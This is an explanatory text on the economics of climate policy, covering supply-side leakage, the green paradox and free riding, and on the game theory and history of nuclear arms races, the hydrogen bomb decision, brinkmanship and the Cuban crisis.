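Peter Erickson, Michael Lazarus and Georgia Piggot estimated in 2018 that each barrel California left in the ground would reduce world oil use by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels, so *r*, the share replaced by other producers, is between 0.4 and 0.8. In the middle of that range, leaving a barrel in the ground prevents about $40 of damage worldwide, which is less than the $99 it would prevent with no replacement but still twice the producer's lost profit. If the United States counted only its own losses, the saving would fall from about $10 to $4 on the lower estimates.

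Leakage also happens when a country cuts its consumption. Fuel becomes cheaper for everyone else, and some factories move abroad. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed 25 modelling studies in 2014 and found that leakage typically undid 5% to 25% of the cut, with an average of 14%. A charge on the carbon content of imports brought the average down to 6%. This leakage is modest, and industries that cite it as a reason to do nothing are exaggerating. A country that cuts production and consumption by equal amounts can in principle avoid the price effect, because the two cuts push the price in opposite directions.

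The other problem is that policies that start weak and are due to become strict can lead fossil fuel owners to sell sooner. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn made this argument in 2008 and called the effect the "green paradox". Suppose an owner can make $40 on a barrel today or $60 in ten years. At an interest rate of 3%, the later sale is worth about $45 now, so the owner waits. If the government announces a $20 tax that will start in ten years, the later sale is worth only about $30 now, and the owner sells today. A $20 tax that starts at once doesn't have this effect, because it also cuts the profit from selling today to $20, so waiting is still more profitable.

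Sinn's theory works best for owners who can pump more at will. Most producers would first have to drill new wells, and the prospect of strict limits makes that investment less attractive. One of the few direct tests used a 1990 American law that limited sulphur pollution from power plants starting in 1995. Corrado Di Maria, Ian Lange and Edwin van der Werf (2014) found that coal prices fell between those years, as the theory predicts. There were some signs that plants burned more coal, but none that they switched to coal with more sulphur. The study covered a different pollutant in a single country, so it isn't conclusive for oil, but it suggests that the effect on prices is easier to find than the effect on emissions.

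### Free riding or a fight at home?

Most economists have explained weak climate policy by free riding between countries. A country pays the full cost of its own emissions cuts, while most of the benefit goes to other countries. Scott Barrett showed in 1994 that a treaty countries are free to leave may therefore attract very few members when the gains from cooperation are large. William Nordhaus derived that a self-interested country acting alone would set a carbon price equal to the global social cost of carbon times its share of world output.

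Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, turned this into a test. In their model, a person in country *i* gets a benefit *b*(*A*) from the world's total emission cuts *A* and pays a cost *c*(*a*) for the country's cuts per person, *a*. If the country has *P* people, one more unit of cuts per person adds *P* units to the world total. A government that cares only about its own people therefore keeps cutting until

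*P* × *b*′(*A*) = *c*′(*a*)

The right-hand side is the cost of the last unit cut, which is also the carbon price needed to achieve that cut. The left-hand side grows in proportion to population. Countries that differ only in population should therefore have carbon prices proportional to their populations, whatever the exact costs and benefits are. A government that cared about the whole world would charge the same price whatever its country's population.

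The table compares this prediction with the study's average carbon prices for 2020. The middle column shows each country's share of world population multiplied by the EPA's figure of about $190 a tonne for that year.

| Country | Price if it counted only its own share | Actual price |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $8 | $0.73 |
| Japan | $3 | $1.93 |
| Sweden | $0.25 | $67.40 |

The actual order is the reverse of the predicted one. Sweden's carbon price was some 270 times what self-interest would justify, while the United States' was less than a tenth of what self-interest would justify. Across 195 countries, Schmidt and colleagues found no significant link between population and carbon price. This held when they excluded China and India, and when they controlled for income, fossil fuel use, quality of government and expected climate damage.

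This is good evidence that free riding is not the main reason some countries do more than others, but it is weaker evidence on why nearly all of them do too little. A carbon price is only one kind of policy, and the United States relied more on fuel standards and subsidies. Sweden also sets part of its policy through the European Union, a much larger bloc.

*Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2020) argues that climate policy is explained more by conflict inside each country, between those who would gain from it and those who would lose, than by free-riding between countries. As *Comment* (Kennard and Schnakenberg, 2023) summarises the argument, the free-riding account predicts that countries will match one another's policies and will do nothing without a formal agreement, but the evidence supports neither prediction. On Aklin and Mildenberger's view, a country's policy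 should change when power moves from one side to the other, even if no foreign government has done anything new.

Kennard and Schnakenberg disputed this reading. The equation above gives them some support, because it does not imply either of the two patterns. A self-interested country makes some cuts without any treaty, since *P* × *b*′(*A*) is above zero. If each further cut by others makes the remaining damage less severe, the country should also do less when others do more, rather than match them. So the unilateral cuts many countries have made do not refute free riding. Sweden's price is harder to explain this way, because it is far higher than self-interest would justify. In *Reply*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) maintained that evidence of free riding is persistently absent.

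American policy since 2009 fits the domestic account well. The Obama administration set up a group to estimate the social cost of carbon, President Trump disbanded it in 2017, President Biden restored it in 2021, and Trump disbanded it again in 2025. America's share of the world's population hardly changed over those years, and neither did the basic science. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it two years later, after a change of government. But American policy also shows some sign of free riding. Between 2017 and 2020, federal agencies counted only the harm inside the United States, which put the social cost of carbon at between $1 and $7 a tonne.

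Experts involved in the UN climate process lean towards the domestic account. In a survey by Ulrike Kornek and colleagues, which Schmidt's team cites, they ranked opposition from special interests as the most important obstacle and free riding below most others.

Free riding and domestic conflict are compatible explanations. Most of the benefit of a carbon tax goes abroad, so a politician who proposes one has little to offer voters at home, which makes it easier for a coal company and its workers to defeat it. Free riding means a self-interested country would do little, and domestic conflict can hold policy below even that level, as the American price suggests. Penalties for countries that do not cooperate would help with free riding, but they would do much less for a government that already wants to act and is blocked by its own coal regions. Compensating miners might achieve more in that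 case.

### Cheap solar power changes the payoffs

Governments still plan to produce more fossil fuels. IISD's *Governments' Fossil Fuel Production Plans Continue to Steer World Further From Paris* (2025) presents the 2025 Production Gap Report, which adds up countries' plans for coal, oil and gas. Planned output for 2030 is 120% above the level consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C and 77% above the level for 2°C, up from 110% and 69% two years earlier. Of the 20 major producers in the report, 17 plan to increase output of at least one fuel, according to CarbonCopy's *Nations to produce 120% more fossil fuels in 2030 than needed*. The Global Carbon Project expected fossil carbon dioxide emissions to rise by 1.1% in 2025, to a record 38.1 billion tonnes.

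Governments may not be able to sell all the oil and coal they plan to produce, however. Each may hope to be among the last sellers in a shrinking market, but not all of them can be. Demand depends partly on the price of the alternatives, which has fallen very fast. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of electricity from new large solar farms in 2024 at 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 90% less than in 2010. The cost of large battery installations fell by 93% over the same period.

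A country compares the extra cost of clean energy with its own share of the harm. Suppose a government counts $23 of damage to its own people from each tonne of carbon dioxide. It will not act alone if avoiding a tonne costs $50, but it will if the cost falls to $10, even if every other country free rides. Once clean power is cheaper than fossil power, people switch without thinking about the climate. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, according to the research group Ember, largely because households and factories wanted to escape expensive and unreliable grid electricity.

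Cheap solar solves only part of the problem. Electricity is about a fifth of the energy that people and businesses use directly, and solar panels cannot easily replace jet fuel or the coal used in steelworks. In the earlier example, solar power at 5 cents prevents a new coal plant but has to fall below 3 cents to close an old one. Falling demand also makes fossil fuels cheaper for the remaining buyers. As solar gets cheaper, the owners of existing plants and oilfields face a greater threat, and some will spend more on lobbying for tariffs, subsidies and planning rules that keep solar out.

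## How mutual fear built the nuclear arsenals

The usual explanation is that states build nuclear weapons because of what another state has or might get. Unlike oil, which a company would sell even if it had no rivals, these weapons earn their owners nothing. The United States began its atomic bomb project because it feared a German bomb. The Soviet Union then feared the American bomb, China feared both superpowers, India feared China, and Pakistan feared India.

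The political scientist John Herz described the general mechanism in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). It works in four steps:

1. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each worries that others will attack or dominate it.
2. Each acquires power in order to be safer.
3. That power makes the others less safe, and they prepare for the worst.
4. Their preparations make the first state less safe, so it acquires more power.

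Mutual fear can lead states to arm even if none of them wants conquest. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) compares their situation to a stag hunt, but with difficulties that hunters don't face. A peaceful government cannot bind its successors to stay peaceful, and many means of defence also work for attack. Before the First World War, for example, Britain wanted a navy strong enough to keep its sea lanes open, but any navy that strong could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies.

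Fear can also keep governments from considering the peaceful option. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo on whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and recommended building. It left out the case in which neither did.

### When one state's safety threatens another

According to Jervis, how much states frighten each other depends on two conditions. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. A rough measure is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. The second is whether a state can tell a rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones.

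| | Defence has the advantage | Attack has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons are easy to tell apart** | Peaceful states can be safe without alarming anyone | Defence is expensive, but a state that builds offensive weapons gives itself away |
| **Weapons are hard to tell apart** | States alarm each other, but only mildly | Peaceful states arm like aggressors, and each has reason to strike first |

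Beliefs about these conditions matter as much as the facts. In 1914 most European leaders thought that attackers had the advantage, but the war soon showed that trenches and machine guns favored defenders.

Nuclear weapons fit the table oddly because the ability to retaliate protects a state much like a strong defence would. No state can reliably stop a large missile attack, but a state whose missiles would survive one can deter it by threatening to strike back. The threatening weapons are therefore those that could take away a rival's ability to retaliate. They include missiles accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos, and missile defences, which could stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. The state that builds missile defences sees them as purely defensive, but its rival may see them as part of a plan to strike first.

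### When an arms race settles and when it runs away

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, put this kind of rivalry into equations between the world wars. Let *x* and *y* be the amounts of arms that two states have. The speed at which each amount changes is

d*x*/d*t* = *k* × *y* − *a* × *x* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *l* × *x* − *b* × *y* + *h*

The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. The numbers *a* and *b* measure how much the burden of each state's own arms slows its build-up. The terms *g* and *h* stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead a state to arm even against a disarmed neighbour. Negative values of *g* and *h* stand for goodwill.

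The race settles at a fixed level if *a* × *b* is greater than *k* × *l*, and otherwise it grows without limit. Suppose two identical states start with no arms, have a grievance of 10, and adjust once a year. In the first case, they react weakly (0.2) and feel the burden strongly (0.4). The second case swaps these two numbers.

| Year | Arms of each state, weak reaction | Arms of each state, strong reaction |
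|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 22 |
| 5 | 34 | 74 |
| 10 | 45 | 260 |
| 20 | 49 | 1,867 |

In the weak case, arms level off at 50, where the burden slows the buildup (0.4 × 50 = 20) as much as the rival's arms and the grievance together drive it (0.2 × 50 + 10 = 20). In the strong case there is no such level, and the race goes on until a state runs out of money, changes its policy or goes to war.

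An arms race can settle even if only one of the two states is calm. Suppose the nervous state keeps the strong reaction of 0.4 and the weak burden of 0.2, while the calm one has a reaction of 0.1 and a burden of 0.3. Then *a* × *b* is 0.06, which is more than the 0.04 for *k* × *l*, so the race settles, with the nervous state at 350 and the calm one at 150.

Goodwill is not always enough to prevent a runaway race. Suppose the two states with strong reactions have goodwill of −10 instead of a grievance of 10. If both start with 40, each cuts its arms by 2 in the first year, then by more each year until they have none. If both start with 60, each adds 2 in the first year and then more each year, even though their goodwill is the same as in the first case.

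Jervis's first condition helps explain the size of the reactions. When defence has the advantage, a state can offset a rival's new weapons with a smaller addition of its own, the rival's reply is smaller still, and the race dies down.

Richardson's equations assume that governments react automatically, without planning or guessing what the other side wants. Jervis thought the theory fitted the years before 1914 well, but it fits Cold War warhead counts less well. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and had shrunk by a quarter by 1986, while the Soviet stockpile kept growing. Warhead counts may be a poor measure, since the United States was also making its missiles more accurate. The two governments may also have been responding to different things.

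### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Within weeks Lewis Strauss, a member of the commission that ran American nuclear weapons work, proposed an all-out effort to stay ahead by building a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "super". A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion in a form of hydrogen. The fuel is cheap, and adding more makes the explosion bigger, with no natural limit.

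The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the super a better than even chance of working within five years, but none of the eight members present supported an all-out effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build it, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke it.

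The six also answered the argument that the Soviet Union would build the super anyway. They wrote that American work on it would not deter the Soviets from trying, and that if the Soviets used one, the United States could do comparable damage in return with its large stock of atomic bombs.

The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against building the hydrogen bomb. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), their memorandum to President Harry Truman, all five agreed that the Soviets could probably build the bomb in about the same time as the Americans. They also agreed that it might add little to the area the United States could destroy by 1956, and that American and Soviet programmes would intensify the arms race. Gordon Dean opposed giving up the bomb, fearing that this would hand the Soviet Union a monopoly. Henry Smyth opposed building it and pointed out that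 a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed.

These people disagreed about which game they were in. Strauss wanted a lead, as a player in a prisoner's dilemma does, while Fermi and Rabi saw a trust dilemma. The six thought that building the bomb would harm the United States whatever the Soviets did, so they saw restraint as the dominant strategy.

Much of the dispute was about how dangerous it would be to hold back alone. The six thought the danger was small, because the atomic stockpile would still deter an attack. Jervis quotes advocates of the hydrogen bomb who thought that if the Soviets got it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Under the threshold formula for a trust dilemma, a state that would lose nine times as much by holding back alone as it would gain from mutual restraint needs to be 90% sure that its rival will hold back too,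 and nobody in Washington was that sure of Stalin.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), who headed the armed services, told the defence secretary that sole Soviet possession of the hydrogen bomb "would be intolerable". Truman found their case persuasive. On 31 January 1950 he met three advisers for seven minutes and asked whether the Russians could build one. When they nodded, he said there was no choice but to go ahead.

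McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He thought Truman chose correctly between the options in front of him, but that somebody should have given him another. Truman asked whether the Soviets could build the bomb. The answer would have been yes whether or not Stalin was open to a deal, so Truman could not learn from it whether restraint might be mutual.

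### Could restraint have been mutual?

Bundy argued that both governments missed the option of banning hydrogen bomb tests, an idea he developed from Fermi and Rabi's pledge. No country could be sure its bomb worked without testing it, and the United States had just shown that it could detect an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union from outside its borders. A ban would therefore not have required inspectors on Soviet soil, whom Stalin would have refused, and both sides could have continued their theoretical work. Neither government raised the idea with the other. In Washington, secrecy limited the debate to a few people, and nobody asked Fermi and Rabi to explain their proposal further.

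Soviet evidence makes it doubtful that Stalin would have copied American restraint. In autumn 1945, after a press report about a possible bomb a thousand times more powerful, Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, sent a physicist to question Niels Bohr about it. According to sakharov.space, a website about the physicist Andrei Sakharov, a Soviet group began designing a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, 19 months before Truman's decision. Sakharov, who was in the group, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have carried on.

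The Soviet programme was also partly a response to fear. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* traces the creation of Sakharov's group to reports from the spy Klaus Fuchs, which were so detailed that Soviet leaders took them as proof of an intensive American effort. The Americans had only a small programme at the time, but the Soviets expanded their own in response. The Americans then launched a serious effort because the Soviets might be ahead.

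Holding back alone would also have harmed the United States less than Strauss feared. The Soviets tested a device in August 1953, only nine months after the first American hydrogen explosion in November 1952, so Truman seemed to have acted just in time. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) explains that the Soviet device was a large atomic bomb boosted by some fusion, and that the Soviets first tested a design like the American one three years after the Americans did. Herbert York, the former Livermore director, worked out what would have happened if the United States had started only after the 1953 test. Merely repeating its actual programme would have produced a hydrogen bomb by April 1956, about five months after the Soviets. In the meantime, the United States would have had far more atomic bombs than they did.

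Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought that no president could have survived the political damage of an apparent Soviet breakthrough. He was probably right about an unconditional promise, but the objection is weaker against proposing a test ban, since a Soviet refusal would have left Truman free to go ahead with more public support. Stalin might well have refused, and the two sides could have quarrelled over whether a ban covered a boosted bomb like the 1953 device. Still, Truman would have lost very little by making an offer, and there was no other way to find out whether Stalin would agree.

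### Arsenals at the peak and in 2026

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and had fallen to about 12,187 by the start of 2026. Most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated). The table shows its updated figures for 2026.

| Country | Warheads available to the military | Including retired warheads | Trend in available warheads |
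|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 | Possibly rising |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 | Falling slowly |
| China | 620 | 620 | Rising |
| France | 290 | 370 | Stable so far |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | Rising or about to rise |
| India | 190 | 190 | Rising |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | Rising |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | Stable |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | Rising |

The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are taking apart warheads they had already retired. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put the latest rise at about 130 warheads, though part of it comes from a revised estimate for Russia. Britain raised its ceiling to 260 warheads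 in 2021, and President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that France would expand its arsenal. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

China's arsenal is growing fastest. It had about 290 warheads in 2019, and since 2020 China has built some 320 silos for long-range missiles. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach that number, China would have to add about 95 warheads a year from 2026, up from about 20 in 2025. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, consider the projection feasible but note that earlier American projections were too high. In 1984 American military intelligence projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, when the Pentagon counted only in the low 200s. Kristensen and colleagues found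 no evidence that China will match the United States. Even 1,500 warheads, a Pentagon projection for 2035 that has not appeared in its recent reports, would be less than half the current American stockpile.

Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that China is expanding its arsenal mainly in response to American weapons that could destroy its missiles on the ground and American defences that could stop the rest. A calculation shows why this could require so many missiles. If a country has 100 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 90 of them, it has ten left to retaliate with. If the enemy then builds a defence that stops 80% of incoming missiles, only two get through. The country now needs 500 missiles to get ten through, but an arsenal of that size looks to the enemy like preparation for a first strike.

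### Fear, lobbies and prestige

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, compares fear of rivals with two other explanations for these arsenals. In his domestic model, scientists, military services and politicians promote the bomb because it brings them budgets, influence or votes. In his norms model, leaders want the bomb because they think a great power should have it.

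India is a good test because the models predict different timing. China tested its first bomb in 1964, but India did not test one until 1974. If fear of China had been decisive, India would probably have responded faster. Sagan emphasised that Indian scientists had lobbied for a test and that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, who was unpopular at the time, became more popular after it. For France he stressed prestige, because French leaders saw the bomb as a way to restore their country's standing. West Germany and Italy faced the same Soviet threat but did not build one.

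The hydrogen bomb also had lobbyists. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, pressed Truman for a crash programme, and Truman complained of "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*. The air force disliked Oppenheimer partly because he supported air defence and smaller battlefield weapons, which competed with its bombers for money and bomb material. But the lobbyists won by talking about the Soviet Union. Without a frightening rival, they would have had a weak case to make to Truman, who seems to have had few doubts about the decision anyway.

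Domestic interests may explain the kind and cost of weapons better than they explain why the race exists. The United States is replacing its land-based missiles with a new one, Sentinel, which is at least four years late and about 81% over its original budget. Kristensen and Korda write that officials dismissed alternatives that appeared workable and might have been much cheaper before approving it. Fear of Russia and China can explain why the United States wants reliable missiles, but not why it chose Sentinel. But if domestic interests had been in control, it would be hard to explain the large cuts of the 1990s, after the Soviet threat had collapsed. Sagan was also asking why states get the bomb at all, which may differ from why they later build thousands.

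### Which races are avoidable?

If two states arm only out of fear, each would gain by convincing the other that it is peaceful. Saying so is not enough, because an aggressor would say the same. The political scientists Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd have argued that a state can show its intentions by doing something an aggressor would be unwilling to do, such as giving up weapons mainly useful for attack.

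Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is peaceful. A peaceful rival would make a certain cut in its attacking forces 80% of the time, and an aggressive one only 10% of the time. If the government sees the cut, the chance that the rival is peaceful rises to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 89%

That would be enough for a hunter who needs to be 75% sure of the partner. If the cut gave up so little that an aggressor would also make it 80% of the time, the estimate would stay at 50%. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut half a million troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The announcement was convincing because the cuts made an invasion of Western Europe harder.

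A state can safely send such a signal only if it would survive being wrong about its rival. States with secure nuclear forces are well placed to do this, since giving up a few hundred warheads would not leave them defenceless. The United States was also fairly secure in 1949, with its atomic stockpile, but it gave up a chance to learn something about Stalin.

Glaser argues that arming can be a state's best choice when a rival really is aggressive or when attack has a large advantage, and that holding back in those cases might invite a war. A race is avoidable when a state builds more than its situation requires, or builds weapons that threaten a rival's ability to retaliate when other weapons would have protected the state equally well. By this standard, Truman had good reason to order research on the hydrogen bomb, but not to do so without offering a test ban.

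Applying the standard to China is harder, because experts disagree about what its government wants. Zhang's account implies that limits on American missile defences would slow the build-up. His best evidence is that China stopped building in the 1980s, once it could strike back at Soviet cities. According to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, Tong Zhao, another specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, thinks Chinese leaders believed that looking weak was inviting American assertiveness. He thinks they wanted to undermine American confidence more broadly. A government with that aim might keep building even if the United States limited its defences. The United States could find out which account is more accurate by offering such limits in exchange for a cap on Chinese missiles, but it would have to be willing to give up some of its advantage.

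## Why nuclear deterrence depends on a real chance of war

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack would benefit it. The threat can work only if the adversary sees some chance that its aggression would lead to war. Deterrence therefore uses the danger of war deliberately, whereas in an arms race driven by fear, the danger is a side effect that each state would prefer to avoid.

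### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

Suppose the United States promises to answer a Soviet invasion of West Germany with nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union invades anyway. The promise has failed to prevent the invasion, and keeping it would bring Soviet missiles onto American cities, so a president who picks the best remaining option will break it. Soviet leaders can work this out in advance, so they may not believe the promise.

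Retaliation may be pointless even after a full nuclear attack. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on American nuclear war plans, argued to 80,000 Hours that the nuclear winter caused by the attack would starve most people in the attacking country within a year, so firing back would only slightly speed up their deaths.

In his 1959 lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) listed four ways to make such a threat plausible. A state can commit itself irrevocably, stake something it will lose if it backs down, leave the other side unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. A machine that fired automatically would make the threat very convincing, but any mistake would then start a war.

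In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) found a solution, which he called the "threat that leaves something to chance". Rather than promise to start a war, a state can create a situation in which one may break out whether or not anyone chooses it, through a false alarm, a misread order or an officer's panic. Schelling compared this to two people in a rowing boat. If one says he will tip the boat over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, it might tip over by accident, so the other has a good reason to row.

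The chance of war has to lie outside the control of the government making the threat. If a government says only that it might retaliate, it still has to decide later whether to do so, and its adversary will expect it not to. But troops stationed in the path of an invasion can deter even if they are too few to win, because nobody can be sure that a fight with them would stay small.

Threatening a partial risk of war is also safer than threatening certain war, because the threat may fail. A government that threatened certain war must then either go to war or lose its credibility, while a government that created a one-in-twenty chance of war will probably avoid it. Schelling called the deliberate use of such risks brinkmanship. He pictured the brink as a slope that gets steeper, on which either side may slip and drag the other down.

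### How much risk a side will accept

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, turned brinkmanship into a calculation. Let *w* be the value of winning a dispute, *s* the cost of backing down and *d* the cost of nuclear war. If a side could win by accepting a risk *r* of war, holding out would have an expected value of

*w* × (1 − *r*) − *d* × *r*

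Backing down is worth −*s*. Holding out is at least as good as backing down when

*r* ≤ (*w* + *s*) / (*w* + *d*)

Powell calls the fraction on the right the side's "resolve." It is the highest risk of war that the side would accept to win.

| | Value of winning | Cost of backing down | Cost of war | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side with more at stake | 20 | 30 | 480 | 10% |
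| Side with less at stake | 20 | 5 | 480 | 5% |
| Side with more at stake, costlier war | 20 | 30 | 980 | 5% |
| Side with less at stake, costlier war | 20 | 5 | 980 | 2.5% |

Doubling the harm a war would do to both sides roughly halves each side's resolve but does not change which side has more. This is why the side that cares more about a dispute has an advantage in it, even when each side's arsenal could destroy the other country.

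If both sides knew these numbers, there would be no crisis. The side that would accept only 5% would know its rival could outlast it, so it would give way before running any risk. Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. Powell compares them to an auction in which the bids are levels of risk. The higher bidder wins, but both sides run the risk up to the point where the lower bidder quits.

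A side usually stops well short of its limit, because in a real crisis taking a little more risk improves its chance of winning but doesn't guarantee a win. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of about 1.5%.

Each side gains from seeming willing to accept more risk than it would. In Powell's model, a state that looks tougher can expect a better result, because its rival gives up sooner. States therefore have a reason to make public vows, move troops and build a reputation for recklessness. But if a weak-looking state improves its reputation until the two seem evenly matched, the risk of disaster rises, because neither can tell who should give way. In an earlier model, from Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988), however, the more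 resolute state does not always win, and clearing up misperceptions can make a crisis less stable.

### What happened in Cuba

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. *We Haven't Got But One More Day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the crisis as a game of chicken in which the risk of a crash rises every day that neither driver swerves. President Kennedy needed a risk high enough to make the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdraw the missiles, but low enough for Kennedy to tolerate. If Kennedy had been the side with more at stake in the first two rows of the table, he would have needed a risk between 5% and 10%.

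Neither leader could keep the risk within such a narrow range. Kennedy put the chance of war at 20% on the day the blockade began, and some accounts say he later put it between one in three and one in two. Ellsberg, then a junior adviser, and his immediate superiors put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, because they thought the much weaker Soviet Union had to back down. Ellsberg later concluded that the higher estimates were right and that he had not known how much control the leaders were losing.

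On 22 October, before Kennedy announced the blockade, the Soviet leadership decided not to let the crisis lead to war. Five days later a local Soviet commander, who read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended, shot down an American spy plane over Cuba.

On the same day, the crew of a Soviet submarine near the blockade line considered firing a nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know was aboard. Dixit and his co-authors give two accounts of what stopped them. In the familiar one, which a crew member told at a conference in Havana in 2002, three officers had to agree to fire and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. In a more detailed account by the historian Serhii Plokhy (2021), luck played a larger part. American planes dropped flares so they could photograph the submarine, and its captain mistook this for an attack and ordered his crew to dive and prepare the torpedo. Arkhipov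 was still outside because a signals officer had got stuck in the tower with his searchlight, so Arkhipov saw an American destroyer signal an apology. The captain then cancelled the order.

Both accounts support Schelling's view that war could have begun against the wishes of both governments, although it is uncertain how the United States would have responded to the torpedo. The historian Marc Trachtenberg concluded that senior American officials believed this at the time and used the risk deliberately. But he found very little factual basis for the popular belief that leaders lost control of events in 1914, as H-Diplo's *Policy Roundtable II-5* (2023) recounts. If leaders usually keep control, much of the uncertainty must be about what they will choose. Rose McDermott and her co-authors argue in the journal *International Security* that a leader's emotions can provide the element of chance.

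The shared risk of nuclear war may also get too much credit for Khrushchev's decision to withdraw the missiles from Cuba. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed rival by threatening a conventional military success too limited to make the rival escalate. The United States was much stronger around Cuba, so Khrushchev may have feared a nuclear war and also the loss of the missiles to an air strike. He also got American promises in return, one not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

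### The fear of being second

A different danger arises if striking first brings an advantage. Schelling imagined a man who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this kind of fear could trap two rational players. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth *h*, suffering one is worth −*h*, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side also sees a probability *P* that the other will attack for no good reason, perhaps through madness or a mistake. Waiting is then worth (1 − *P*) − *P* × *h*, and attacking is worth (1 − *P*) × *h*. Waiting is better as long as

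*P* < 1 − *h*

If a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, each side can tolerate almost a 50% chance that the other will attack. If a surprise attack is worth nine-tenths as much, a 10% chance is enough to make attacking the better choice. Schelling expected to find that small fears reinforce each other, but two perfectly rational players who know both probabilities will instead either both wait or both attack at once.

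The gradual spiral appears once the sides depend on imperfect warning systems. A system set to report an attack on less evidence will miss fewer bombers but mistake more seagulls for bombers. If one side grows more afraid and lowers its standard of evidence, it becomes more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other side a reason to lower its own standard. Both would be safer with less sensitive systems. In a symmetrical version of the model, they would even prefer having no warning systems to an arms race in sensitivity. But an agreement to limit sensitivity is hard to enforce, because an inspector can count radars but cannot see how much evidence a general will require before firing.

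Schelling's remedy was to protect the weapons. Missiles that would survive a surprise attack, such as those on hidden submarines, help deter one and give leaders time to find out whether an alarm is real. In his 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling called for forces that would not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when warning lights flashed.

Missiles in fixed silos are less well protected. A government that fears losing them can keep them ready to fire within minutes and plan to launch on warning, which means firing after its sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. This helps deter a surprise attack, since the attacker might hit only empty silos. But a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents, and less from a submarine near the coast, so the leader may have ten minutes or less to decide. The United States and the Soviet Union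 both built the ability to launch on warning, even though their submarines could have retaliated later.

### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack, and fighter planes took off. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of missiles, and called off the alert within minutes. Software that simulated an attack had got into the live warning system.

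Soviet satellites reported five American missiles on 26 September 1983. Tensions were high because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket flames.

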